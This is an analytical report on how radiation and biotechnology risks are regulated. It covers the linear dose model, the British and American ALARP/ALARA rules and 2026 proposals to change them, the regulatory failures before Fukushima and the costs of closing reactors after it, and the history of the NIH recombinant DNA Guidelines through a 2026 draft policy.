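The best-known evidence comes from about 94,000 survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Since 1950, researchers have compared their causes of death with estimates of the dose each received. Above about 100 mSv, deaths from solid cancers (those other than blood cancers) rise in proportion to dose. Below that level, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect, according to a 2007 statement by the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow. The statement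 appears in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2026 proposal for new radiation rules.

Low doses are hard to study because their predicted effects are so small. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, which makes 20,000 deaths in a group of 100,000 people, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 130 in either direction. If everyone in the group received 100 mSv, the model predicts 500 extra deaths, which would be noticeable, but at 10 mSv it predicts only 50, which could easily be due to chance. A larger group helps, but then a slight difference in smoking between the people being compared can produce an effect of the same size.

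The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) is useful because it is large and because its subjects, like the people whom regulators protect, received their doses gradually over years at work rather than in an instant, as bomb survivors did. The researchers matched dose records to death records for 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States, of whom 28,089 had died of solid cancer. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that the death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray of accumulated dose, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. (For the penetrating radiation they studied, a gray is roughly a sievert.) A worker with an accumulated dose of 20 mSv would therefore have a death rate from solid cancer about 1% higher than an unexposed colleague's.

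Restricting the analysis to doses below 100 mSv roughly doubled the estimated slope but also widened the margin of error. The researchers lacked smoking histories, but leaving out lung cancer made only a modest difference, so smoking probably does not explain the result. The Million Person Study of American radiation workers and veterans has also found a linear relationship for some cancers so far, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

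Critics of the model point out that cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to small doses. Some infer that radiation is harmless below a threshold. Others argue for hormesis, the idea that low doses are good for people. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the model. Among other changes, the petitioners wanted to double the limit for workers to 10 rem a year and raise the public's limit to the same level. The agency refused in 2021. It found no compelling evidence for applying hormesis to radiation protection, and no authoritative advisory body that supported doing so.

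The argument for a threshold is stronger than the one for hormesis, but it is incomplete. NRC staff wrote in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if DNA repair worked perfectly at low doses or if a single track of radiation could do no damage. The body's later defences against tumours are efficient, but cancers can bypass them. A 2020 review of low-dose studies concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. In a document the Swiss government published, France's radiation safety institute, IRSN, advised that 100 mSv should no longer be the dividing line in the evidence, although it saw no reason to change Switzerland's permitted doses.

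None of these studies can test the model at 0.02 mSv, a dose 5,000 times lower than 100 mSv. The risk there might be zero, or it might be higher than the model predicts. But regulators have to assume something, and there is less evidence that such doses are harmless than there is for the model. The model is a reasonable basis for weighing the costs and benefits of a precaution, as long as nobody mistakes the deaths it predicts at very low doses for observed deaths. The ICRP itself warns against multiplying tiny doses by large populations to predict deaths.

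### Britain's target of 0.02 mSv

British law requires employers to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). To apply this to nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two levels for each kind of risk. The risk from any new plant should not exceed the higher level. Once the risk is down to the much lower level, called a basic safety objective, inspectors need not press for further reductions.

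The objective for people living outside a nuclear site comes from a short calculation. British safety policy treats a risk of death of one in a million a year from work activities as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. Dividing that by the risk per sievert gives the dose:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 Sv = 0.02 mSv a year

This dose is 135 times less than the average person in Britain receives from all sources, and a quarter of the dose from one transatlantic flight. Fingleton calls it a clear example of over-regulation. He notes that the ICRP and the UK's health agency recommend planning for no more than 0.3 mSv a year from a single source, and that Canadian and Japanese operators typically use between 0.1 and 0.3 mSv.

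Under the linear model, background radiation causes cancer too, so comparing a dose limit with background radiation does not show whether the limit is too strict. It is more useful to estimate the value of the reduction in dose. Lowering one person's dose from 0.1 to 0.02 mSv a year reduces their risk of death by 4 in a million for each year of exposure. At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per death avoided, that is worth about $57 a year. If a thousand people would otherwise receive the higher dose, the reduction would justify spending only about $57,000 a year, which would pay for little redesign of a nuclear plant.

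Defenders of the objectives reply that they are not binding and only tell inspectors when to stop asking for improvements. This is formally correct, and such a rule should save money. But the ONR's principles also describe the objectives as reflecting modern standards and expectations, and a company that meets them must still make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable. Fingleton found that both companies and inspectors treat the numbers as targets. The regulator also lowered its dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. In this clear case of a regulatory ratchet, companies faced a stricter standard because they had done better than they needed to.

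The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR Consultation Document* (2026), published in July, proposes to raise the off-site objective from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year, and the objective for employees on a nuclear site who do not work with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv. The objectives would become "regulatory focus levels", and inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant meets them. The document states that the levels are not targets for companies.

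Under the linear model, 0.1 mSv carries a risk of five in a million, so the ONR has given up the old derivation. It chose the new figure after considering doses around existing sites, modern designs and how accurately anyone can measure such small doses. The ONR plans to publish the final principles by the end of 2026, but it intends to update the risk levels only after a government panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable. That panel was due to report by June, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, but the ONR was still waiting for its findings in late July.

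### ALARA and the price of a dose

The American counterpart of ALARP is the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the legal limit. When the NRC rejected the petitions in 2021, it said that a company complies by taking reasonable measures and does not have to reach the lowest possible dose or use every available method.

The NRC now says that practice has drifted away from this, and that inspectors and companies have come to expect every possible dose reduction, however small. Companies differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and they generally spend well above the agency's own price for avoiding it.

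That price is $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars. A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or of a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. In NUREG-1530, its guidance on the subject, the NRC multiplies a value of a statistical life by the risk of fatal cancer:

$9.0 million × 0.00058 per rem = $5,220, rounded to $5,200

The risk coefficient here is slightly higher than the usual 5% per sievert (0.0005 per rem), and the value of life is out of date. With the usual coefficient and the Transportation Department's current value of $14.2 million, the price would be $7,100.

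The difference can change a decision. Suppose 20 workers are about to repair a pump, and each would receive 0.5 rem. Temporary shielding that costs $15,000 would halve their doses, saving 5 person-rem in total. At $5,200 per person-rem, that saving is worth $26,000, so the company should install the shielding. A second layer, also costing $15,000, would halve the remaining dose and save another 2.5 person-rem. That is worth $13,000 at $5,200 per person-rem, which is too little to justify the second layer, but $17,750 at $7,100, which is enough. A company that compares today's costs with a price in 2014 dollars will therefore reject some measures that are worth their cost.

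The expensive British filters probably cost more than their benefit is worth at either price per person-rem. One ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit for a member of the public is 0.0001 mSv (0.00001 rem) a year. If the filters spared 100,000 people that full dose every year for 60 years, they would save 60 person-rem, worth $312,000 at the NRC's price. Far fewer people would be spared that much, because emissions disperse with distance.

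Some precautions also create risks. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott about workers who wear respirators and full protective suits to avoid low levels of airborne radioactivity. The equipment slows them down and can cause heat stress, which may harm them more than the radiation would.

Spending above $5,200 can still be worthwhile, because a lower dose can save money. Companies must restrict access to areas of high radiation and carry out more surveys there, which makes the work slow and costly. Greenwald (2026), of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, adds that workers who try to minimise their time near a source also tend to work more efficiently. She doubts that abolishing ALARA would reduce costs overall and argues for better guidance instead.

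### The American proposal of July 2026

Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, on the grounds that they led to absurd results, such as making plants guard against radiation below natural levels. The NRC's response, announced on 1 July 2026, accepts only part of that criticism. The agency keeps the linear model because it found no accepted alternative ready for use in regulation. It also considered relying on fixed thresholds below which it would treat radiation as safe, but concluded that the science did not support them. The main limits would stay at 5 rem a year for workers and 100 mrem a year for the public.

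However, the NRC proposes to remove ALARA from the regulations. Its replacement, a "graded approach to dose management", would require companies to take more precautions as the expected dose passes certain thresholds.

| Expected dose in a year | What would apply |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 100 mrem | Training in radiation safety |
| Worker, above 500 mrem | Monitoring of the individual's dose |
| Worker, above 5 rem | A planned extension of the limit, or an existing special procedure |
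| Public, below 25 mrem | No need to analyse further reductions |
| Public, 25 mrem or more | A comparison of costs and benefits |

The NRC would put the public thresholds and the $5,200 test of what is reasonable in guidance, as one acceptable way to comply. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) point out in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* that the duties at 100 and 500 mrem are already law. Guidance that the NRC has yet to write will therefore largely determine what a company must do for a worker who expects to receive, say, 3 rem.

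Although the main limits stay the same, several provisions would let people receive more than they can now, or more easily.

- A company could let a worker receive up to 10 rem in one year if the total over five years stayed within 25 rem. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy could not take part. An existing procedure also allows 10 rem, but it requires a lifetime dose history, and no company has used it since its creation in 1991.
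- Any company could apply for a public limit above 100 mrem. The present ceiling of 500 mrem on such requests would go. The applicant would have to show why it needs the higher limit, for how long, and why the public would still be safe.
- The standard for radioactive emissions would rise from 10 to 25 mrem a year. A plant that exceeded 25 could propose a higher figure of its own, below 100, if reducing its emissions would cost too much.
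- A company would have to report an unplanned dose above a worker's annual limit only if the five-year total also exceeded 25 rem.

The NRC calculates that a person who received 10 mrem a year for 70 years would have an added risk of fatal cancer of about 0.04%, and 0.09% at 25 mrem. These risks are small compared with the 20% of people who die of solid cancers anyway, but they are far above one in a million a year. Hardly anyone would receive such doses, since the calculation assumes a hypothetical person at the edge of the site. When the Environmental Protection Agency studied 412 facilities for the existing standard, most caused doses of no more than 1 mrem a year and none exceeded 10. This suggests that the higher limit would do little harm, but also that the old one was not difficult to meet.

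NRC staff have denied that plants could ignore emissions below the new level. At a public meeting reported by ASNT (2026), a professional society for industrial testing, David Garmon said that 25 mrem was a threshold for reporting to the agency, and that companies would still have to monitor and record their emissions down to zero.

### The dispute over dropping ALARA

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026), chairman Ho Nieh said the agency was removing "unnecessary ambiguity" and leaving the dose limits unchanged. He expects little change at existing large reactors but thinks companies designing smaller ones could move faster if they knew exactly what the rules required.

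The industry agrees. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute told McDermott that companies would keep looking for ways to reduce doses and would not let them all rise to the limits. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has complained that ALARA often turns into minimising dose when it should balance costs against benefits (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). Some supporters of nuclear power also wanted higher dose limits. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, recommended them in a 2025 report, according to the American Nuclear Society's *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits*.

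The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, argues that the NRC would contradict itself if it accepted that every dose carries some risk but dropped the duty to avoid doses where reasonably possible. In the group's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), its director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, said that the proposal would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money. The group fears that companies will spend less on shielding. Lyman told McDermott that ALARA already allows trade-offs with cost, and that the NRC should improve it.

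The NRC answers that it considered clarifying ALARA but decided that this would not solve the problem permanently. But its replacement goes further than a clarification. The proposed definition of the graded approach requires precautions that keep doses within the limit, whereas ALARA requires reasonable reductions below it. A company could use the $5,200 test to justify omitting a measure, but it is much less clear that the NRC could use the test to require one.

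This matters because the annual limit for workers, 5 rem, is high. By the NRC's risk coefficient, that dose adds a 1 in 400 chance of fatal cancer, and a worker who received it every year for 40 years would face an added risk of about 10%. Workers actually receive far less, which the agency attributes largely to efforts founded on ALARA. The ICRP recommends an average of no more than 2 rem a year, a figure the NRC previously declined to adopt, partly because actual doses were already lower. Higley told McDermott that the United States may need to adopt the international limit if ALARA goes. Her argument is hard to rebut, because dropping ALARA would remove one of the reasons the NRC gave for keeping its limit.

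Others think the existing limits are too loose, whatever happens to ALARA. The Committee to Bridge the Gap's *FINAL CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026) argues that research since the NRC set those limits has shown low doses to be more harmful than scientists had believed. Evidence is also growing that radiation can cause cataracts at lower doses than experts once thought. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements has recommended cutting the yearly limit for the lens of the eye from 15 rem to 5. The NRC considers the cataract findings preliminary and would leave the limit as it is.

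It is uncertain how much doses would rise. Greenwald expects little change at power plants, because an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, sets demanding standards that insurers watch. She is more worried about industrial radiography, in which workers use radioactive sources to inspect welds and other parts. Radiographers receive some of the highest doses of any workers and have no equivalent body. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, told Nuclear News that employers might offer rewards for accepting higher doses, which would mean workers' consent was not entirely free. She still favours a graded approach, with individual monitoring from 100 mrem.

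The NRC estimates the savings at about $10.5 million a year, of which $9.53 million would go to industry and just under $1 million to state and federal regulators. At $14.2 million per death avoided, one additional death a year would outweigh them. The linear model predicts one such death for every 2,000 person-rem added to the total dose of workers and the public. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University who thinks people have consistently misread ALARA, called the savings "quite small" and said that worried workers' demands for higher pay could cancel them out. The NRC did not put a figure on every benefit, and quicker development of new reactors could be worth much more. Greenwald doubts that ALARA slows their development, because new designs can easily meet the existing limits and American companies will have to follow international standards to sell reactors abroad.

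The proposal could not take effect until the NRC made a final decision. The agency refused requests for more time to comment, and the comment period closed on 31 August. Peace Magazine's *Radiation Protection* had reported a plan to publish final rules in November 2026, but that schedule was based on a draft in April, and the draft came out in July. The rule was still pending in late August (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*), and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA from its own rules in 2025, without public consultation. Those rules cover the test reactors that it authorises outside the NRC's licensing.

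## Weak oversight before Fukushima and costly caution after it

Radiation dose limits mostly apply to plants that are working normally. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's north-east coast, and three of its six reactors melted down. Japanese regulators had required too little protection against a danger they knew about. The reactor closures that followed in Japan and Germany probably caused more deaths than they prevented.

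### The warnings

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so the cooling system still needs power. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and emergency diesel generators started. The tsunami arrived less than an hour later. The main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, and the water rose to about 14 metres. It wrecked nearly all the generators, along with wiring, batteries and the pumps that drew cooling water from the sea. Fuel in the first reactor began to melt that evening.

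*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), published by the National Diet of Japan, called the accident "manmade". The commission, appointed by Japan's parliament, could demand documents and interviewed 1,167 people. It found that the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there. Managers asked for more research instead of building defences, and gave NISA the figure only four days before the accident.

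Earthquake protection was also late. Companies had until June 2009 to check their plants against a stricter guideline from 2006. TEPCO moved its own deadline to January 2016, and by March 2011 it had reinforced none of the three reactors that melted. NISA knew the work was necessary but allowed the delay. It also told companies they did not need to plan for a complete loss of power because the chance was small, and then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. After the September 2001 attacks, American regulators ordered plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site to fire or explosion. NISA did not pass these measures on to TEPCO, and the commissioners thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

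NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it lacked its own expertise. When it planned a new rule, it asked the companies what they intended to do. They negotiated through a lobbying association and had reason to resist, because new requirements could interrupt the operation of existing reactors and help opponents in court by implying that the plants had been unsafe. Regulators had assured the public that the plants were safe, so they were reluctant to demand improvements.

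The commissioners called this regulatory capture. The evidence for capture is stronger than usual, because NISA failed to enforce even a guideline it had told companies to apply. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. But fear of lawsuits and shutdowns explains the delays well enough without culture, and American regulators made a similar concession to the owner of Davis-Besse.

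### What prevention might have cost

In 2008 TEPCO's staff thought that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the accident at ¥23.4 trillion. At an assumed cost of ¥50 billion, adequate defences would have been worth building if they lowered the chance of such an accident by just over 0.2 percentage points over the plant's remaining life.

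A regulator could not have known which plant the next great tsunami would hit. Protecting all 17 of Japan's nuclear power sites at that price would have cost ¥850 billion. To justify that expense, the protection would have had to lower the chance of one such accident anywhere in the country by about 3.6 percentage points. Given Japan's history of tsunamis, the spending still looks reasonable.

It is less certain that an order from NISA would have worked. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, because a wall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have kept out the much larger real one. The commissioners also suspected that the earthquake had caused a small leak in the first reactor, which no tsunami defence would have prevented.

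But there were options besides a seawall. At Tokai, farther south on the same coast, the owner had raised the wall around its seawater pumps after a new local estimate of tsunami heights, and two of three emergency generators kept working. At Fukushima Daiichi, one air-cooled generator survived at reactor 6. Reactors 5 and 6 escaped core damage, although they were also easier to cool because they had been shut down for inspection. Watertight rooms and a few generators in safer places would have been cheap and would not have required predicting the exact height of the water.

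### Radiation, evacuation and money

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) reviewed the health evidence ten years after the accident. Its chair, Gillian Hirth, told the UN Information Service (2021) that nobody had documented any harm to Fukushima residents' health that was directly attributable to radiation. The committee thought future health effects, such as cancer, were unlikely to be discernible.

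Some extra cancer deaths may still occur. The parliamentary commission cited dose estimates for about 14,000 residents of three of the more contaminated municipalities. In the first four months, 57% received 1 mSv or less from sources outside the body, 42.3% received between 1 and 10 mSv, and 0.7% received more. Even if everyone in the middle group had received 10 mSv, the linear model would predict only three or four extra cancer deaths, too few for any survey to detect.

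Workers received higher doses, 167 of them above 100 mSv. In 2018 the government accepted, for compensation purposes, that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. The main dispute concerns thyroid cancer, which screening has found in several hundred young people. UNSCEAR attributes these cases to sensitive ultrasound tests, which detect tumours that might never have caused symptoms. *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, Kataoka's article for a Japanese anti-nuclear group, calls the committee's finding of no health effects "unilateral".

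The evacuation killed far more people than radiation has been shown to. The government ordered 146,520 residents to leave, widening the zone from 3 to 20 kilometres within a day. Many had to move several times, some into more contaminated areas. Sixty patients from hospitals and nursing homes died that March from complications of the move. The Asia Pacific Initiative (2026), a think tank, reports 2,301 deaths in Fukushima as of March 2020 linked to the disaster's indirect effects, such as exhaustion and interrupted medical care. Some of these people had fled the earthquake or tsunami rather than the radiation. But neighbouring Miyagi, where the tsunami killed many more people, recorded fewer than 1,000 indirect deaths, so the evacuation probably caused most of those in Fukushima.

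Some evacuation was reasonable, since the accident could easily have become worse, but it was unreasonable to move frail patients without suitable transport or care. Regulators had begun to review the emergency guidelines in 2006 but worried that stronger precautions would alarm residents who had heard for years that nuclear power was safe.

The government's figure of ¥23.4 trillion, about $160 billion at the time, covers compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant. The Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, estimated in 2019 that the total could be between ¥35 trillion and ¥81 trillion. If avoiding a death is valued at $14.2 million, even the government's figure is equivalent to more than 11,000 deaths, so counting only deaths greatly understates the harm.

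### What the closures cost

By May 2012 Japan had shut down all its reactors, which had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi used regional price differences to estimate how prices affected deaths at different temperatures in 21 large cities. Where prices rose, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014, slightly more than the 1,232 deaths they cited from the evacuation. The cities held only 28% of the population, so the national total was probably higher.

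The study's weakest assumption is that higher prices alone explain the extra deaths. The government was also urging people to save electricity, and some may have turned down the heating for that reason. Any resulting deaths would still be due to the shutdown, but cheaper electricity would not have prevented them.

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of power plants, demand, fuel prices and renewable output. They used it to predict what each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and estimated the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mainly from air pollution deaths.

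Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha had put the cost at about $12 billion a year in their 2020 working paper, and the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* took its headline from an early draft. The large revision shows how much the result depends on modelling choices. It is hardest to know how the rest of the power system would have developed, because investors might have built fewer wind and solar farms if more nuclear power had been available.

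Even the lowest estimate of the closures' cost is hard to justify by the reduced risk of accidents in Germany. By 2011, the world's nuclear plants had run for more than 14,000 reactor-years, with three major meltdowns. At that rate, ten reactors would have one meltdown about every 500 years. For avoided accidents alone to justify €3 billion a year, each accident would have to cost about €1.5 trillion, ten times the Japanese government's figure for Fukushima. The closures also reduce the amount of nuclear waste to store, but according to the working paper, even the largest estimates of the two benefits combined are far below $12 billion a year.

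Caution may also have prevented the construction of new plants after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimated that the air pollution those plants would have avoided had led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. They projected the earlier growth in nuclear construction forward, which gave 389 more plants than the world has, according to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. They then used satellite measurements to estimate how much cleaner the air would be with those plants.

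That trend is the estimate's weak point. The United States accounts for 141 million of the lost years, but American companies had stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s, when construction costs were already soaring. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking the total literally, and they could not quantify the accidents avoided by building fewer plants. They also found that countries that built few new reactors kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and that these old reactors were more likely to have accidents.

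### Deaths per unit of electricity

Hannah Ritchie of the research website Our World in Data compiled average death rates from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour in *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* A terawatt-hour is roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
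| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The death rates for wind, nuclear and solar differ too little to mean much. The rates for coal and gas come from European plants, and plants with poorer filters kill more people.

Most of the deaths in the nuclear figure come from two accidents, Chernobyl (433) and Fukushima (2,314). Estimates for Chernobyl vary widely because most of the predicted cancers are undetectable. The Anthropocene Institute's *What if Chernobyl had been a coal burning power plant* (2026), which favours nuclear power, gives a range of 50 to 5,000, and some critics' estimates reach tens of thousands. But the world has generated about 97,000 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity, so nuclear power would have had to kill about 270,000 people to match the average death rate for gas.

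An average of past deaths is a poor guide to the chance of an accident worse than any so far, such as a large release upwind of a major city. It also leaves out abandoned towns and the cost of cleaning them up. Treating the Japanese government's bill for Fukushima as equivalent to 11,000 deaths would raise the nuclear death rate about fivefold, to roughly 0.15, which is still far below the rate for gas but above the rates for wind and solar.

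### The case for closing, and the restarts

Defenders of the closures answer that a society may reasonably pay extra to avoid a disaster that could empty a whole region. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germany's residents supported the policy. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that people see the risk of a nuclear accident more clearly than deaths from air pollution, which are hard to trace to a particular power plant. Defenders also blame the pollution on Germany's failure to close coal plants sooner. German renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, while coal output stayed roughly constant. But if the reactors had stayed open, the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power.

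The argument for closure was stronger in Japan, where the accident had discredited the regulator and nobody could credibly say which plants were safe. That justified a pause while inspectors checked each plant, starting with those most exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis, but it is a weaker reason for keeping every reactor shut for years.

A more independent agency, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, replaced NISA in 2012. Its standards, which took effect in July 2013, also apply to existing plants. Owners must plan for larger earthquakes and tsunamis, keep mobile pumps and generators, and add equipment to control the plant after a terrorist attack. By convention they also need the consent of local governments, which can take longer than the safety review. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026) counts 15 reactors restarted since the disaster, out of the 54 Japan had before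 it. The latest, reactor 6 at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, restarted in January 2026, eight years after passing its main safety review. In November TEPCO delayed the restart of a second reactor there because of a construction problem, according to *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026).

The strongest recent evidence for caution comes from the Hamaoka plant, whose owner, Chubu Electric, had falsified data about the plant's earthquake resistance. The Nuclear Regulation Authority said in July 2026 that the company had tried to hide data even after the investigation began. In September its president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors. Because Japan now judges plants individually, Hamaoka can stay shut without forcing the others to close.

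## Genetic engineering in laboratories, crops and human embryos

Biologists restricted genetic engineering, the direct alteration of an organism's DNA, before it had harmed anybody, whereas nuclear regulators mostly tightened their rules after accidents. The rules on genetic engineering have since diverged by use. American laboratories follow funding conditions that became much looser within a few years. Developers of modified crops need a licence in most countries and often wait years for it. More than 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

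### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

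In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Nobody could enforce this pause, but researchers appear to have kept to it.

About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume research. They had almost no data on the risk, so they agreed to match each experiment's precautions to a rough guess at its danger. They relied on physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, and biological containment, which uses strains too weak to survive outside it. One such strain was an *E. coli* that Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama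 bred to depend on chemicals scarce in the human gut.

The second barrier could be very strong. For many experiments, the first official rules required a strain of bacteria with a survival rate outside the laboratory of no more than one in 100 million. If a technician spilled a billion of them, no more than about ten would survive.

### What the NIH Guidelines require

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar proposals into its Guidelines in June 1976. Following them is a condition of funding. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an institution that takes NIH money for such research must apply the Guidelines to all of it, including experiments that somebody else pays for.

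The Guidelines set four levels of physical containment, which closely resemble the biosafety levels that laboratories use today.

| Biosafety level | Example of what people handle there | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary good practice at an open bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and filtered cabinets for work that could create a spray |
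| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Air that flows inwards, double doors, and cabinets for all open work |
| 4 | Ebola virus | A sealed laboratory, with air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets |

Each institution also needs an Institutional Biosafety Committee, which reviews proposed experiments and checks that the containment is adequate. It has at least five members, two of whom have no other connection with the institution. A few kinds of experiment need approval from NIH as well.

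### Why NIH relaxed the rules

The first version of the Guidelines banned six kinds of experiment and required high containment for many others. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to travel to Porton Down, a British military research centre, to find a suitable laboratory. Genentech, a new Californian company, assembled its insulin gene from chemicals, a method the Guidelines barely restricted, and succeeded first.

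By then evidence was accumulating that the early fears were exaggerated. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts on gut infections concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, weakened by decades in culture, could not easily become an epidemic germ. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then tested the central worry directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the modified bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus. Biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium that acquired such a gene by accident would seldom make a working protein from it.

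NIH lowered its containment requirements for recombinant DNA research in January 1979 and again over the next few years. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment. Members of Congress had introduced more than a dozen bills to make the rules binding on everyone, but none passed. In 2019 NIH stopped reviewing individual gene therapy trials, which the FDA was already reviewing.

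Relaxing the rules has worked well, as no known outbreak has come from the routine gene-splicing that worried people at Asilomar. But the reassuring experiments used a weak strain of one bacterium, so they provide little evidence about the risks of work on dangerous viruses, for which the United States later wrote separate rules.

### Who set the terms

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, and were thus making public policy in private. The organisers of Asilomar had kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. NIH both funded and regulated the research, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

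The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, reacted by halting some of the research in 1976 and asking a panel of residents to examine it. After months of study, the panel came to nearly the same view as the scientists and recommended letting the work go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The city made those rules law in 1977. In 1978 the US health secretary, Joseph Califano, added more members from outside science to NIH's advisory committee.

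Some scientists thought they had been too cautious. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later thought the pause was a mistake. Kennedy's objection to the procedure is still a good one, but the results suggest self-interest did less damage than he feared. The scientists began with rules that slowed their own work, and had published evidence when they loosened them.

### The 2026 draft

The Guidelines apply to a harmless bacterium with one added gene but not to an unmodified germ that can kill. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy covering all research on known or potential hazards to human health, including natural pathogens and toxins (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). The main changes below come from a comparison that NIH (2026) published with the draft.

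| Subject | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified pathogens | Not covered | Covered if they cause disease in humans |
| Review by part of a committee | Not allowed | Allowed for several kinds of low-risk work |
| Lowering containment | NIH must approve every project | NIH must approve first requests for the two most dangerous groups of agents |
| Incident reports | Available through freedom-of-information requests | Posted on the institution's website |
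| Modified plants | Some experiments need committee approval | Not covered |

The draft therefore loosens the rules for routine work and tightens them for natural pathogens. Both changes make sense, since the danger depends on the organism and what researchers do with it. Institutions would have to tell NIH about serious incidents immediately and send a full report within 30 days. They could also report near misses confidentially to a new national centre. NIH promises not to punish them for what they disclose there unless someone was infected or an organism escaped into the environment.

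That promise matters because the draft otherwise relies heavily on public disclosure, and a laboratory that must post every accident online has a reason to describe accidents as minor or overlook them. University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) describes a 2025 change that already requires institutions to publish the minutes of committee meetings.

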